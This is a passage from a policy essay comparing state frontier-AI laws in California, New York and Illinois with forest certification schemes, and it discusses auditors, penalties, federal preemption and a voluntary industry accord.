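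The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups. That seems exaggerated, because a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, though if it trains a large enough model it must publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law a step forward but thought its penalties weak and wanted stronger minimum standards and rigorous outside evaluation.

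The sponsors therefore won a law by giving up the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost companies most. The value of this compromise depends on whether later laws build on it, which New York and Illinois soon tested in rather different ways.

### One text in three states

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

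The amended version, signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. It repeats a sentence from SB 53 about developers taking "due care" almost word for word, as the text published by the New York State Senate shows. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept some extra powers. A new office in its financial regulator can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so the state can tighten some requirements without passing another law.

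Illinois used California's SB 53 as the starting point for a stricter law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's definitions and most of its duties, then adds a yearly audit of whether the company has complied. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither of the other two states requires a similar audit.

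So California's modest law led to a weaker law in New York but gave Illinois a basis for a stronger one. Cashore and Stone hoped that a modest timber standard would be easier to raise later, and this happened with AI law in Illinois within ten months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and a company that has written a safety report for them has little reason to withhold it from the other 47.

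### Whether promises helped or hindered

SB 53 is unusually clear evidence that private rules can complement public law, because the legislature said the idea came from companies' own practice. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. The voluntary frameworks showed that the rule was workable, and the inconsistent reporting gave lawmakers a reason to make it compulsory.

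However, the law required only what companies were already willing to do. They had to publish their frameworks, but they did not have to stop training a dangerous model, which Anthropic had once promised to do. The frameworks may even have hurt the case for SB 1047 by offering politicians an easier alternative. Nobody can know how the 2024 debate would have gone without them, and opponents had plenty of other arguments.

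The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest candidate for crowding out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Earlier that month, some of the demand for a binding law had come from the industry. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, according to CIO Dive. Newsom also called for national action. Three weeks later, the companies had a voluntary agreement rather than a binding law.

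But the accord probably didn't prevent a law that was about to pass, since the administration had opposed strict AI regulation long before it. In December 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. When a law is this unlikely, campaigners lose little if companies make promises in the meantime.

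The accord could do more damage later, if Congress becomes willing to act and the companies can say they already have auditors. In the environmental experiments, a promise reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry joined it, and the accord includes most of the leading American developers. Voters may react differently to AI, though, especially when they hear the people building it describe it as dangerous. Researchers could test this directly by telling half of a group of voters about the accord and then asking the whole group whether audits should be compulsory.

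Federal law could also override the state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that a ban would be hard to pass without federal rules to replace the state laws. A weak federal standard might get more votes, and the accord could be its first draft.

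Illinois has partly prepared for this problem by letting companies follow federal rules in place of the state's only if the federal rules also require independent audits. But that condition would not protect the state's law if Congress expressly overrode it, and under its own terms, SB 53 would give way in that case too. Campaigners asking for a national law should therefore ask for a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that want a single national rule will resist this, so backing such a minimum is a better test of a company's support for regulation than a general statement in favour of it.

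### Private auditors under public authority

Illinois will rely on private auditors, as forest labels do. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture, the first firm Anthropic chose to evaluate it, would probably have trouble meeting the last condition because it runs a joint business with Anthropic.

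California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedure for removing a designation, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws unless they are on the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor who breaks the rules, and the state can remove that auditor from the register.

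| | Forest Stewardship Council | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Only to use the label | Yes, every year | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who can disqualify a bad auditor? | Assurance Services International | The act names nobody | The state |
| Who writes the standard? | Members, with a third of the votes for environmental groups | The company, under headings set by law | Depends on the audit |
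| What can follow a bad result? | Loss of the certificate | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Possibly a lawsuit |

The two states' arrangements would work better combined, because Illinois requires an audit and California can remove a bad auditor from its list. Neither state removes the conflict of interest that forest auditors face when the companies they audit pay them. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law. Campaigners could ask it to collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

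The Illinois audit is also weaker than a forest audit in one respect, because the auditor will mostly check whether the developer followed its own framework, and a company with a vague framework could pass easily. By contrast, an FSC auditor checks a logger against rules that environmental groups helped to write. The AI auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before giving copies to the public and the state.

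In California, a company might still pay for a voluntary audit to protect itself in court. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A hospital suing over a cyberattack, for example, could still win against a company that had passed its audit. Companies might also pay for an audit if large customers' contracts required one from a designated organisation.

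Both California bills became weaker before they reached the governor. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has the agency consider existing standards, including those written by auditors, which makes it more important for campaigners to influence documents such as AEF-1 early. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

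The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. Supporters compared AI audits to audits of financial statements, but the Chamber was right that standards were missing. AI evaluators have no agreed rules for what risk of catastrophe is acceptable, as accountants do for what counts as revenue. But if legislators had waited for the standards, nobody would have had much reason to write them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits.

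### Where the laws fall short

**Speed.** The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. By then, if open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, anyone will have been able to download the equivalent of a July 2026 model for more than a year. The EU could not punish breaches until a year after it imposed the duties (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Some of the laws do at least provide for updates. From January 2027, a California department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered, which gives campaigners a regular date for proposing changes.

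**Penalties.** Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is about eight minutes of revenue at that rate. An EU fine of 3% of a year's sales at the same rate would be about $2 billion.

Suppose a company of that size could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safety test that its framework requires. In California, it would still profit after paying the fine, unless a court counted the breach as a hundred separate violations. In Europe, if the same conduct also broke EU law and drew the maximum fine, a 5% chance of being caught would cancel the expected gain. A public lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine, but campaigners should still ask states to tie penalties to revenue.

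Campaigners can't bring the lawsuit themselves, because in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law. In California, members of the public may report a critical safety incident, but the emergency office only has to review reports from developers. Under the EU's deforestation law, by contrast, officials must assess any complaint backed by verifiable evidence. California also keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymized summary each year, so a group like EIA would have little information to use.

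**Expertise.** California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency management agencies, which know more about fires and floods than about machine learning. People who understand frontier models can earn far more at AI companies than at these agencies. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts the cost of running California's auditor scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend about $200 million a year on evaluation. A state can rely on private auditors for some expertise, but its officials need enough of their own to notice when an auditor has missed something.

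The EU's law applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, much as its deforestation law applies to Brazilian soy, but a Chinese developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market. The state laws will also miss many foreign developers, either because they earn less than $500 million or because they have no presence that an American court can reach. A fine also can't undo the release of an open-weight model.

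Brazil's soy moratorium pushed little forest clearing abroad, but AI development could move more easily if a law forced American companies to stop, because Chinese developers are only months behind. Current laws are unlikely to push much development abroad, because writing a safety report and paying an auditor cost very little compared with training a model. A law that required long pauses would need similar rules in China to keep development from moving.
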